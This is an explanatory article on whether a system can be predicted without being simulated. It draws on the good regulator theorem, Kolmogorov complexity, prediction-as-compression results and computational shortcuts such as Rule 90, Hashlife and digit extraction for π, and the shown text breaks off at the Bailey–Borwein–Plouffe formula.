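# Can prediction succeed without simulation? Shortcuts, lossy prediction and the good regulator theorem

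## What counts as predicting a system, and what counts as simulating it?

Predicting a system means stating in advance something about what it will do, while simulating it, in the everyday scientific sense, means running a second process that imitates it. Computer simulation came into science through meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Computer Simulations in Science*, 2013). In such fields the two activities go together. A weather service, for example, predicts tomorrow's air pressure by stepping equations for the atmosphere forward in time. But prediction can also be done without simulation. Babylonian astronomers forecast eclipses from the intervals between earlier eclipses, with no physical model of the Moon's motion.

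Researchers in several fields ask whether one can predict a system without simulating it. A reader raised the question on the web forum LessWrong, in the discussion of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), which argues that language models, trained to predict the next word of a text, face a harder task than the people who wrote the text. One commenter replied that it is possible for practical purposes, but that the more a prediction has to reveal about its subject, the more of an isomorphism to a simulation the predictor has to contain. An isomorphism is a one-to-one matching between the states of two systems that preserves their transitions. The commenter cited the good regulator theorem in support. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claims that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic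 with the system it regulates.

The reply is hard to test as it stands because it doesn't define a measure of how revealing a prediction is, or of how much of an isomorphism a predictor contains.

### The prediction task

A target system has a state, a rule that updates the state, and an output. For example, a dial might have twelve positions, numbered 0 to 11, and move forward five positions at every tick. Its state is its position x, and its rule adds 5 to x, then subtracts 12 if the result is 12 or more. Its output might be the position itself, or only a lamp that lights when the position is even. Starting from 0, the dial moves to 5, 10, 3, 8, 1 and so on.

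"Predict the dial" is not yet a task. Four things have to be fixed:

- the feature, meaning the function of the state or output that the predictor must get right (the exact position, say, or only whether it is even);
- the tolerance, meaning how large an error may be and how often one may occur;
- the lead time, which could be one tick or a thousand;
- the starting information, which could be the rule and the present state, or only a record of past outputs.

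Familiar kinds of forecast differ in the first two items. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes point predictions, such as where a planet will be on a given date, from predictions of the range a variable will fall in and from global predictions about the tendencies of a whole system.

A claim that one prediction task is harder than another can be meaningless if it doesn't specify how accurate the predictions must be. Yudkowsky had written that predicting internet text is harder than being a human. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that a human brain also makes predictions, such as the activity of the light receptors in its own retina, and that without a limit on accuracy this task is as hard as predicting text. The commenter argued that the difficulty of two tasks can be compared only when each has a performance threshold. Yudkowsky agreed that the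 tasks are equally hard if both require perfect prediction, but replied that he had meant only that training on human text does not limit a model to human ability.

Starting information can matter just as much, as Yudkowsky's best example shows. A hash function scrambles a text into a short string, and for a good one, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string. Suppose a web page prints a hash and then the text it came from. The writer only had to choose a text, compute its hash and print the hash first, but a predictor that reads from left to right has to recover the text from the hash. If the text came first, anyone with the hash function could predict the hash exactly, although the process that made the page is equally simple in both cases. The dial shows a milder version of the same effect, since a record of the lamp alone is enough to predict the lamp forever but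 never enough to work out the position.

### How engineers use the two words

Control engineers, who design devices that steer other systems, draw the line between simulation and prediction by starting information alone. In MathWorks' *Simulate and Predict Identified Model Output*, a guide to software for fitting models to measured data, simulation computes a response from the inputs and the initial state, while prediction also draws on outputs measured along the way. The guide's example is

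y(t+1) = 0.9y(t) + 1.5u(t),

where u is the input and y the output. To simulate, an engineer starts from y(0) = 0, feeds in the inputs 2, 1 and 4, and gets 3, then 4.2, then 9.78, with no measurement after the start. To predict, she reads the sensors at time 10, finds an output of 16 and an input of 12, and computes the next output as 0.9 × 16 + 1.5 × 12 = 32.4.

Simulation and one-step prediction use the same equation, but errors last longer in simulation. An error in the starting value shrinks by only a tenth per step in the simulated run, whereas a one-step predictor starts afresh from each new measurement. The measurements help less as the prediction horizon grows, and MathWorks notes that prediction with an infinite horizon gives the same result as simulation. By these definitions, the engineer can predict without simulating, but that doesn't answer the LessWrong question, because her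 predictor contains the same model of the target as her simulator.

In *Unreal Is Here* (2026), Ben Recht wrote that he was still not sure how to draw a boundary between prediction and simulation, but he considered two criteria. The first is opacity, since people tend to call a model a "simulation" when they can explain each part of it, and a "black box" when someone has fitted a convenient function to past data. The second is purpose, which he leaned towards in *Purposeful Predictions* (2026). There he drew on a 1975 textbook by the engineer Robert Shannon for the idea that a simulation is a model on which one can try out alternatives. Recht counts language models as simulations of language, but reports that others resist this because the models are too opaque.

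Classifying models by purpose is a sensible way to sort their uses, but it helps less in deciding what a predictor has to contain. The same program would count as a simulation when an engineer tries out alternatives on it, but not when she only wants tomorrow's value. To decide what a predictor has to contain, we need a definition based on what the program does.

### Three meanings of "simulate"

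The strictest meaning of simulation is step-by-step simulation, which computes the target's successive states, or states that correspond to them one for one, until it reaches the wanted output. For the dial, this means adding five repeatedly. The narrow definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a program that uses step-by-step methods to explore the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model, is close to this. The word "approximate" is needed because a digital computer has to cut continuous time into finite steps, so it does not strictly solve the original equations. Even a step-by-step simulation can therefore give inexact outputs.

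One participant in the LessWrong thread used "simulating" more loosely, to mean running a computation comparable to the one that produced the result in the other system. Whether a calculation qualifies then depends on what counts as comparable. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), a paper on links between language models and the brain, gives the extreme example of billions of people clicking from link to link across the web. A calculation like PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, computes their aggregate behaviour using operations on a large matrix. The paper calls this a simulation of the crowd, and predicts that a system that has learned to compute will settle on the dynamics that take less computation. It is not a step-by-step simulation, because nothing in it corresponds to where any one user is.

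Philosophers have similarly broadened the meaning of "simulation". Stephan Hartmann defined it in 1996 as the imitation of one process by another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics objected that this left out simulations of a system's structure, and in 2004 Paul Humphreys allowed the underlying model to represent its object "either dynamically or statistically". The PageRank calculation could count as a simulation if statistical representation is enough.

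Between these two lies a meaning with an exact definition, on which the predictor behaves as a homomorphic image of the target. Let the target have states x and update rule f, and let the predictor have update rule g. A map h from the target's states to the predictor's is a homomorphism if, for every x,

h(f(x)) = g(h(x)).

Updating the target and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then updating the predictor. Unlike an isomorphism, h may merge distinct states. If h keeps only whether the dial's position is odd or even, every tick flips the result, because the dial moves five positions and five is odd. A two-state switch that flips at each tick is therefore a homomorphic image of the twelve-state dial. But if h keeps only whether the position is in the lower half (0 to 5) or the upper half (6 to 11), no rule that uses only the halves can determine which half comes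 next, because the dial moves from 0 to 5, which is in the lower half, but from 1 to 6, which is in the upper half.

The idea has many names. Ashby discussed isomorphic and homomorphic machines in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, and *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) lists coarse-graining, state aggregation, lumpability and model reduction among the terms for such maps in other fields. It traces them to one notion of a model, in which one system models another if the first is a coarse-graining of the second.

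Engineers also need a definition of simulation that tolerates error. Systems can match internally to different degrees, just as their outputs can be more or less accurate. *$S^3$* (2026), a paper on simplified models of dynamical systems, lets each simplified state stand for a region of the detailed system's states and measures how far a detailed state lies from that region. If a suitable pairing of states keeps this distance within a tolerance ε, the simplified system approximately simulates the detailed one with precision ε, and the simulation is exact when ε = 0.

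The map can also go the other way, from a richer predictor to a simpler target. A laptop running a program for the dial has far more physical states than the dial, and many patterns of voltage stand for "position 3". *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) defines emulation using this kind of map. Each state of an abstract machine corresponds to its own bin of physical states, no two bins overlap, and the movement between bins matches the machine's steps.

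All of this assumes a particular map, and people choose different ones. *Heads or Tails* (2025) treats simulation as relative to an observer for practical purposes, and supports this by citing researchers' disagreement over whether language models simulate the systems they describe. The researchers disagree partly about what is being simulated. The pseudonymous writer janus's essay *Simulators* uses "simulator" for a model that produces text by repeatedly sampling from its own predictions and adding each sample to the text it predicts from. A reply in the thread of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* pointed out that such a model simulates the dynamics of text step by step, which is different from simulating the writer in detail.

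### Outputs and insides

A predictor is a faithful model of its target if its internal states and transitions, and not only its outputs, correspond to the target's. Faithfulness is separate from how exact the outputs are. Some exact predictors are faithful and some are not, and the same is true of inexact ones.

| | With a faithful model | Without a faithful model |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact outputs** | Rerunning a random number generator from its seed | Evaluating a closed formula |
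| **Lossy outputs** | Running the right equations of a chaotic system from imperfect data | Reading a table of seasonal averages |

A typical random number generator is a program that stretches a short starting number, the seed, into a long string of random-looking digits. Anyone with the program and the seed can predict every digit by repeating the program's steps. A closed formula also gives exact outputs, but skips the steps. For example, if a dial with 12 positions starts at 0 and moves forward 5 positions each tick, its position after n ticks is the remainder when 5n is divided by 12. Predicting that it will be at position 8 after a thousand ticks takes one multiplication and one division.

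A simulation of a chaotic system may use perfect equations and still fail to forecast what the system will do. The University of Leeds' *Experiments, Prediction And Simulation*, a teaching page for researchers, warns that slight disturbances can radically alter outcomes in systems sensitive to initial conditions. If errors double at every step, a starting error of one millionth of the full range grows to about half the range in nineteen steps. A table of seasonal averages doesn't simulate the air's motion, but it may be enough to predict next July's mean temperature.

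Control theory shows that a system's outputs can reveal little about its internal workings. Take a system x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) and connect a controller that always sets u = −x. The combined system obeys x(t+1) = (a − b)x(t), so its behaviour depends only on the difference a − b. With a = 1.2 and b = 1, or with a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, the state shrinks to a fifth of its value at each step. With the controller disconnected and the input set to zero, the first system grows without limit while the second decays towards zero. In *Reticulating Splines* (2026), Recht gives the general form of this result and a practical case from autonomous driving, in which a simple, inaccurate model of a car's motion performed just as well as a more accurate one. He also warns that two systems with nearly identical behaviour can perform completely differently in a feedback loop. A predictor that has matched its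 target under one set of conditions may therefore fail under another.

Yudkowsky makes a related point about minds. An actress who knows someone well enough to guess which mistakes he will make can act them out on stage without being prone to them herself.

### Measuring what a predictor needs

Exact prediction has a cost in information, and two standard quantities measure it. The entropy of a random variable is the average number of bits needed to record its outcome. If outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy is

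H = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)).

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47. Grünwald and Vitányi stress in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that entropy has a practical meaning, since it is about equal to the shortest average code length that any coding scheme can reach. The best code therefore needs about 470 bits on average to record a thousand tosses of the biased coin.

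Entropy is defined for a source of messages, whereas the Kolmogorov complexity of a single string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. The two quantities can differ greatly. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) gives the example of a source that only ever sends one of two messages. Its entropy is at most one bit, but both messages can have arbitrarily high Kolmogorov complexity. A predictor that already has both messages needs one more bit to determine which one will be sent, while a predictor without them needs a description of the message itself. The average Kolmogorov complexity of a source's messages is about equal to the source's entropy if the source has a short description. In this example the description is long because it has to include both messages.

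Neither quantity measures running time. The program and seed of a random number generator may fit into a few hundred bytes, but computing its billionth output in the usual way takes a billion steps. A stored table gives the answer almost at once but has to hold all billion outputs. A prediction method that takes little time may therefore need a very long description, and vice versa.

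## Can a typical sequence be predicted at all?

Almost no sequence of bits has a description much shorter than itself, and a predictor that does well on a sequence provides such a description. Any one predictor can therefore do well on only a tiny fraction of all possible sequences.

Short descriptions are scarce because there are few short strings. There are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one, so no code can give every three-bit string its own shorter description. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, imagines a company advertising a program that losslessly compresses every sufficiently long file to at most 90% of its size. No such program can exist, because there are too few short files to give each long file a different compressed version.

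To make the count exact, suppose that every program marks its own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality then limits how many programs can be short. If each program of length L is given a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, the weights of all programs add up to at most 1. A program of n − c bits or fewer has a weight of at least 2ᶜ⁻ⁿ, so at most 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs are that short. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so fewer than one in 2ᶜ has a program that saves c bits or more, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows. Programs can save ten bits on fewer than one string in 1,000, and twenty bits on fewer than one in a million, however long the strings are. The generic sequences are the overwhelming majority, on which no program saves a significant number of bits.

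The count assumes that the code was chosen before the string appeared. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* points out that anyone who has already seen a string can design a code that shortens it to "1". The count also assumes that any background knowledge was fixed beforehand. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) define incompressibility relative to some extra information y, which might be a library or a physics textbook. The count is the same for any fixed y, so knowledge gathered before a random string appears does not help shorten it.

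### Prediction as compression

A predictor that gives probabilities can be used to compress data. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method, arithmetic coding. The sender and receiver both run the same predictor. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the predictor's probabilities for the first symbol. She keeps the part for the symbol that actually occurred, divides that part in proportion to the probabilities for the second symbol, and so on. She then sends a binary number that identifies the final interval. The receiver makes the same divisions and uses the number to recover the symbols.

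The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to what happened, and picking out an interval of width w takes about log₂(1/w) bits. If the predictor gave probability pᵢ to the symbol that came i-th, the code length is therefore

L = −log₂ p₁ − log₂ p₂ − … − log₂ pₙ,

and rounding adds at most two bits. The conversion also works in reverse. If appending a symbol to a file makes the compressed version k bits longer, the corresponding predictor gives that symbol a probability of 2⁻ᵏ.

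Suppose a predictor gives the right bit a probability of 0.75 every time. Encoding each bit then takes −log₂ 0.75, or about 0.415 bits, so the predictor encodes 1,000 bits in about 415. Its probabilities for all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences add up to 1, so at most 2⁴¹⁵ of them can have a code this short. That is a fraction of 2⁻⁵⁸⁵, or about one sequence in 10¹⁷⁶.

A predictor that gives the right bit a probability of 0.75 every time does much better than one that guesses right 75% of the time. If a predictor gives 0.75 to its favoured bit and that bit comes up 750 times in 1,000, its loss is 0.415 bits for each hit and 2 bits for each miss, or about 811 bits in total. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, proves more generally that if a predictor's long-run error rate on a sequence is at most r, where r is no more than one half,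 then the sequence's long-run complexity per bit is at most the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability r. For r = 0.25, this entropy is about 0.811 bits. A given predictor can achieve an error rate as low as one in four on only about 2⁻¹⁸⁹ of all 1,000-bit sequences.

*A Tutorial on Online Supervised Learning* (2016) notes that any algorithm errs half the time on average over all 2ⁿ binary sequences of length n, so a low error on some sequences must come with a high error on others. The average is one half because, after any given beginning, half of the sequences continue with a 0 and half with a 1, so either prediction is wrong for half of them.

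Leshem also shows that a predictor's list of errors, together with the predictor, holds all the information in the sequence. The list has a 1 wherever the predictor was wrong and a 0 wherever it was right, so anyone with the predictor and the list can recover the sequence by flipping the predictions marked with a 1. The list is therefore as complex as the sequence, up to a constant. If the predictor is good, the list is mostly zeros and takes little space. When the sequence is generic, so is the list.

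Delétang and colleagues tested these limits by compressing a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, image patches, recorded speech and random data. Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters trained mainly on text, reduced the text to 8.9% of its size, the speech to 23.1% and the images to 53.4%. The random data grew slightly, to 103.2%, while the ordinary compression program gzip left it at 100%. These figures leave out the size of the model. With the model's parameters included, the compressed text was about fourteen times as large as the original.

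### Why simulation does not help

A typical sequence is no easier to simulate than to predict. A simulator that outputs the sequence, together with its rule, starting state and stored data, is a program for that sequence. For a typical sequence of a million bits, this program must be about a million bits long, so it can't be much shorter than one that stores the whole sequence and prints it. Such a simulator already contains the sequence, so someone who doesn't have the sequence can't build the simulator.

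Sufficiently good instruments might predict each toss of a real coin from the way it leaves the hand, but the measurements would have to supply about one bit per toss, so they would contain the sequence in another form. Pseudorandom sequences are an exception, because they only look generic and a short program with a short seed can produce them.

According to *Predictability and Randomness* (2024), an infinite binary sequence is random if and only if it is unpredictable for every effective predictor (roughly, one that a computer could run). Finzi and colleagues describe the same sequences in two other ways, as those whose beginnings are all nearly incompressible and as those where no gambler can profit by betting on the bits.

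However, it is usually impossible to prove that a particular long sequence is generic. Shen gives the example of a string produced by a million coin tosses. Its complexity is almost certainly above 100,000, but no one can prove this from the standard axioms of mathematics. If someone could, a short program could search through all proofs for the first string with a proven complexity above 100,000, and print it. That program would be a short description of the string, but a string with such high complexity has no description that short. Failing to find a pattern in a sequence is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

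### How complex a predictor has to be

Many sequences do have short programs, which raises the question of how complex a predictor for them needs to be. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) considers infinite binary sequences that some program generates. His predictors are programs that read the bits so far and predict the next one, with unlimited time and memory. A predictor learns to predict a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. Legg measures both sequences and predictors by their Kolmogorov complexity, and his comparisons all hold up to a constant.

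Every computable sequence has a predictor about as simple as the sequence. At every step, the predictor regenerates the sequence from the beginning. It counts the bits it has read, runs the shortest program for the sequence until the program has output one more bit than that, and returns the last bit. The predictor is never wrong, and the counting adds only a few lines to the program.

But a predictor can also be much simpler than its target. Suppose a sequence starts with a typical string of a million bits and continues with zeros forever. Any program that generates it must be about a million bits long, but a predictor that always predicts 0 makes no mistakes after the first million bits. The opening string can be any length, so this one predictor can learn sequences of arbitrarily high complexity.

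The trailing zeros make that example look like a trick, because all of the complexity lies in the part that the predictor gets wrong. In a better example from Legg, the generic string repeats forever. A program of a few lines can find the shortest repeating block that fits all the bits so far and predict that it will keep repeating. Each mistake rules out at least one wrong block length, so the program makes at most about a million mistakes. After the last one, it predicts the rest of the sequence correctly, even though the rest still takes about a million bits to describe.

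This matters for the LessWrong claim that a predictor must contain more of its subject the more its predictions reveal about it. Here the predictions eventually become perfect, although the predictor's program contains nothing specific to the sequence. The million bits missing from the program come from observation. Leshem uses a related argument to prove that if a computable predictor makes only finitely many mistakes on a sequence, the sequence is computable. The predictor and the bits up to its last mistake are enough to generate the rest of the sequence. Together, the program and those bits must therefore be about as complex as the target, but the program alone can be tiny. Whether a predictor "contains" its target may depend on whether we count its memory of past outputs as part of it.

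No predictor succeeds on every computable sequence, however. For any predictor, we can construct a sequence on which it is wrong at every step:

1. Run the predictor before it has seen anything, and write down the opposite of its guess.
2. Run it on the bits written so far, and add the opposite of its new guess.
3. Repeat the second step forever.

For example, suppose a predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, or 0 in a tie, and each bit of the sequence is the opposite of its guess. It first guesses 0, so the first bit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second bit is 0. The two bits are now equally common, so it guesses 0 and the third bit is 1. The resulting sequence, 101010…, is easy to continue, but this predictor gets every bit wrong.

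A program for the inverted sequence consists of the predictor and a few lines that flip its answers, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Predicting probabilities instead of bits doesn't help, since the construction can pick whichever bit the predictor assigns a lower probability. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, traces the argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find formal rules for inductive reasoning. The argument shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern, but a different predictor can still predict any one inverted sequence by running the program that generates it.

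It follows that a predictor that can learn all simple sequences must be complex. Suppose it learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It fails on its own inverted sequence, so that sequence's complexity must be greater than n. But the inverted sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, so the predictor's complexity must be at least about n. This limit does not apply to the program that finds repeating blocks, which can learn sequences of any complexity, but only if they repeat.

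Legg shows that a complexity only slightly above n is also enough. His predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and predicts the next bit using one whose output matches the record. Some of these programs stop producing output, and no general method can identify them in advance. The predictor's code therefore includes the number of programs that never stop producing output. Once that many programs have produced the next bit, the predictor can stop waiting for the others. Storing the number takes about n bits, which is nearly all of the predictor's complexity.

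Sequences that only a complex predictor can learn are extremely slow to compute. Legg proves that if some program produces the nth bit of a sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all n beyond some point, then one short, fixed predictor learns the sequence, however complex it is. After n bits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, and follows the first one that fits. This is impractical, since after only 100 bits it has to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each. So for any sequence that a real machine could produce, only a shortage of time or data rules out a simple predictor. Legg adds that his lower bound also holds for measures of complexity that include computing time, because flipping a bit takes almost no time.

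Combining many predictors doesn't avoid the problem posed by the inverting construction either. Sterkenburg describes a weighted average of predictors that shifts weight towards those that have done well. Its total code length exceeds that of a predictor with starting weight w by at most −log₂ w bits, so a starting weight of 1/1,024 means at most ten extra bits over the whole sequence. But an average over all computable predictors is not computable, since otherwise it would fail on its own inverted sequence. Leshem restricts the pool to primitive-recursive predictors, programs whose loops all have a limit set before they start. He constructs a computable average whose long-run error rate is no worse than that of any predictor in this pool, but the average does not belong to the pool.

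### If the world is not drawn at random

An obvious objection to the counting argument is that it treats every sequence as equally likely, when in the world they are not. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems mostly produce data of low complexity. They trained neural networks on tables and images, then used the networks to compress the labels, such as the kind of object in each picture. On most of the datasets, the compressed labels were much smaller than random labels would be, even counting the compressed network and the decompression code. They could therefore reject, with extremely high confidence, the idea that the labels were random.

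The objection defeats any attempt to infer from counting alone that a real system is unpredictable. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) explains that if all labellings are equally likely, the known cases provide no evidence about the unknown ones. Assuming a uniform distribution therefore assumes that nobody can learn anything. How often predictable sequences occur in nature is an empirical question.

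Any predictor does well on only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so a good record shows that the sequence belongs to the special set that the predictor suits. Goldblum and colleagues prove that if labels are random, then with high probability no classifier can compress the full set of labels by many more bits than its own description takes up. A network that compresses its labels by far more than its own description length has therefore almost certainly found real structure in them.

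The argument also applies in full to any random part of a real sequence. Finzi and colleagues mention configuration files that contain randomly generated access keys. If a key is 128 random bits, encoding it with any predictor takes at least 128 bits on average, however well the predictor handles the rest of the file.

The objection does not affect Legg's lower bound, because the inverting construction assumes no distribution over sequences. It is plausible that planets and weather are unlikely to produce the inverted sequence of any particular predictor, but this is less plausible for an opponent in a guessing game who has a copy of the predictor. Sterkenburg also warns that considering only computable sequences is already an assumption about nature, and a hard one to evaluate.

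The counting argument does not rule out exact prediction of a system that follows a short rule from a known starting state. A million positions of the twelve-position dial take millions of bits to write out, but the rule, the starting position and the number of ticks fit into a few dozen bits. The dial's outputs are therefore nothing like a typical sequence, and the only remaining limit on predicting them is the time needed to compute them.

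## When can a predictor skip the steps the system takes?

A predictor can skip steps if it can use a fact about the target's rule that covers many steps at once. Stephen Wolfram points out in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that even if the target has a short description, the predictor still needs a short computation to get from that description to the wanted output.

### Closed formulas

Suppose a rule divides a quantity by e, about 2.718, at every step. If the quantity starts at 1, its value after n steps is exp(−n), so anyone with a pocket calculator can find the value after 100 steps without calculating the earlier ones.

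The formula saves work only because powers can be computed in few steps. The calculator can square 1/e to get the second power, square that to get the fourth, and so on up to the 64th. Since 100 = 64 + 32 + 4, two more multiplications give the 100th power, for a total of eight. Multiplying 1/e by itself 99 times would repeat the steps of the process. Wolfram notes that one or two operations for each binary digit of the exponent are always enough. He adds that most standard mathematical functions can also be evaluated quickly, so a process with a traditional formula almost always has a shortcut. But most processes with known formulas behave in a uniform or repetitive way.

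An exact rule for a sequence may still require computing every step. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten, 2011) discusses a small program whose successive outputs are 1, 2, 5, 10, 21, 42 and so on. Each number can be found by doubling the previous one and adding 1 every other time, but this requires computing all the earlier numbers. The formula (2ⁿ⁺² − 3 − (−1)ⁿ)/6 gives the nth number directly.

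Someone who knows the rule can often derive such a formula with a little algebra, but someone without it has to guess the formula from some of the outputs. Zenil and colleagues tested how well this guessing works on small Turing machines, which are abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape. They ran each machine on 21 inputs, stopped every run after 1,000 steps, and used a formula-finding program to fill in the missing results. The program failed on 45 of the 1,684 selected machines on the first attempt. On a second attempt, with more data from longer runs, it failed on only eight, or 0.47%. Those eight used the most time and memory, and one of them ran for 894 million steps.

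The formula finder therefore beat most of these machines, but the researchers could confirm its answers only by running the machines for longer. In a larger sample, it predicted 45,925 for a running time that was actually 43,739. A formula derived from the rule doesn't carry this risk of error.

### Composing the rule with itself

Some random number generators multiply the last number by a constant, add another constant, and keep the remainder after dividing by a third. A toy version is

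x → 5x + 3 (mod 16),

where "mod 16" means keeping the remainder after division by 16. From 7, it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and so on.

Applying the rule twice gives 5(5x + 3) + 3 = 25x + 18, which is the same as 9x + 2 (mod 16). This new rule jumps two steps at a time, and applying it twice gives a rule that jumps four:

| Steps | Composed rule (mod 16) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5x + 3 |
| 2 | 9x + 2 |
| 4 | x + 4 |
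| 8 | x + 8 |
| 16 | x |

A predictor can find the thousandth value after 7 by splitting 1,000 into 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8 and applying the composed rule for each jump. This requires nine compositions to produce the rules, then six jumps. The generator returns to its starting number every 16 steps, so the jumps of 32 steps or more change nothing, and the jump of eight gives 7 + 8 = 15.

A practical generator might divide by 2⁶⁴ instead of 16, and would take far longer to repeat. But every composed rule would still have one multiplier and one added constant, so 29 compositions and at most 30 jumps would give its billionth output. The shortcut requires the rule and the current number, and it works because composing two rules of this form gives another of the same form. Working out the composed rules requires more computation than two or three steps but far less than a thousand steps,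 and the same rules then work from any starting number.

### Rule 90

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update together, each according to its own state and those of its neighbours. In the one-dimensional automaton called Rule 90, each cell holds a 0 or a 1. Its next value is the exclusive-or (⊕) of its two neighbours' values, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise.

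If the current values are cᵢ, the value of cell i after two steps is

(cᵢ₋₂ ⊕ cᵢ) ⊕ (cᵢ ⊕ cᵢ₊₂) = cᵢ₋₂ ⊕ cᵢ₊₂.

The two copies of cᵢ cancel, because the exclusive-or of any value with itself is 0. Two steps of Rule 90 are therefore equivalent to one step of the same rule with neighbours two cells away. By the same argument, after 2ᵏ steps each cell is the exclusive-or of the starting values of the two cells 2ᵏ places away.

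A predictor can find one cell after 1,000 steps with the same six jumps as before. Each jump doubles the number of cells to look up, so the answer is the exclusive-or of 64 cells in the starting row. Working step by step would require computing about 500,000 intermediate cells. The saving varies with the number of steps. Reaching step 1,023 takes ten jumps, so the answer depends on 1,024 starting cells.

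If the starting row has a single 1, the successive rows form a nested pattern of triangles, and an even quicker test works. Wolfram shows that, for a pattern of this kind, comparing the binary digits of a square's row number with those of its position in the row gives the square's colour. The square is white if the row number has a 0 in any place where the position has a 1. This takes about as many comparisons as the row number has binary digits.

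All of this depends on the rule being linear, which lets a predictor run parts of the starting row separately and combine the results with exclusive-or. Bojić (2026), in *Semisimple–Unipotent Decomposition and the Exact Order of a Linear Cellular Automaton*, credits Martin, Odlyzko and Wolfram with first using algebra in place of direct simulation for Rule 90 in the 1980s. Bojić studies Rule 150, which also includes the cell itself in the exclusive-or, on a ring of cells. On a ring of 1,024 cells, every starting pattern returns after 512 steps. At that point, each cell is the exclusive-or of its own starting value and those of the cells 512 places to its left and right. On this ring those two are the same cell, so their values cancel. A trillion is a multiple of 512, so after a trillion steps the ring is back in its starting state. A step-by-step simulation would need about 10¹⁵ cell updates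 to reach the same result.

Composition helps much less when the rule is not linear. In Rule 30, the next value of a cell is its left neighbour ⊕ (itself OR its right neighbour). Natal and Al-saadi (2024) show in *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition* that this equals Rule 150 plus the product of the cell and its right neighbour. No known cancellation keeps the composed rule small, so they store it as a table with an entry for every possible neighbourhood. A table for jumping k steps has 2²ᵏ⁺¹ entries, so each additional step makes it four times larger.

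Building a table can take more time than it saves. With the best choice of k, the time to compute n steps falls from about n² to about n²/log n. Natal and Al-saadi estimate that a table for jumps of 27 steps would fill 4.5 petabytes, and that a program using it would have to run for about 60 years before overtaking a well-optimised ordinary program.

Some non-linear rules have better shortcuts. *Predicting Non-linear Cellular Automata Quickly by Decomposing Them into Linear Ones* identifies some that break down into linear pieces, so many processors working in parallel can predict them quickly.

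### Reusing repeated blocks

John Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The rule is not linear, and nobody has a formula for what an arbitrary pattern will do. But many patterns leave behind large areas of empty space and repeated debris. *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces* (Gosper, 1984) describes an algorithm, now called Hashlife, that takes advantage of this.

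Influence in Life travels at most one cell per step. The contents of a 4 × 4 block therefore determine its central 2 × 2 block one step later, whatever surrounds it, and an 8 × 8 block determines its central 4 × 4 block two steps later. In general, a block 2ⁿ cells wide determines its central half-width block 2ⁿ⁻² steps later. Hashlife uses this fact as follows:

1. It represents each large block by its four quadrants, each of those by four smaller quadrants, and so on down to single cells. It stores only one copy of any block that occurs more than once.
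2. To advance a 4 × 4 block, it applies the rules of Life directly.
3. To advance a larger block, it advances nine overlapping half-width blocks, groups the results into four new blocks, and advances those.
4. It saves the result with the block, and looks it up whenever the same block occurs again, anywhere on the grid and at any time.

An empty grid 2³² cells wide can be stored as only 33 blocks, one of each size. Gosper tested the algorithm on a "puffer train", a pattern that moves through empty space and leaves debris behind. After the debris settled into a regular pattern, the speed of his simulation doubled every two or three minutes. In *An Algorithm for Compressing Space and Time*, Rokicki (2006) ran a "breeder", a pattern whose population grows with the square of time, for a trillion generations in less than a second, reaching a final population of about 1.3 × 10²¹ cells.

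Hashlife finds repetitions while it runs, so unlike the earlier shortcuts, it needs no prior analysis of the particular pattern. It uses extra memory, and Rokicki found it slower than a conventional program during a warm-up period. Natal and Al-saadi note that it performs poorly on chaotic patterns, which contain few repeated blocks.

Whether Hashlife is a simulation depends on the scale. Within a new 4 × 4 block, it applies the rules of Life as an ordinary simulator would. But it skips most of the breeder's trillion states, so it doesn't simulate the whole grid step by step.

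### A digit of π without the earlier digits

Skipping intermediate outputs does not always save time. Consider a program that prints the digits of π in base 16, where the letters A to F stand for the digits 10 to 15. Its output begins 3.243F6A88. In 1995, Simon Plouffe discovered a formula for π that makes it possible to compute a digit far along this sequence without computing the earlier ones:

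π = Σ (1/16ᵏ) × [4/(8k+1) − 2/(8k+4) − 1/(8k+5) − 1/(8k+6)],

where k runs through 0, 1, 2 and so on. It is called the Bailey–Borwein–Plouffe formula.

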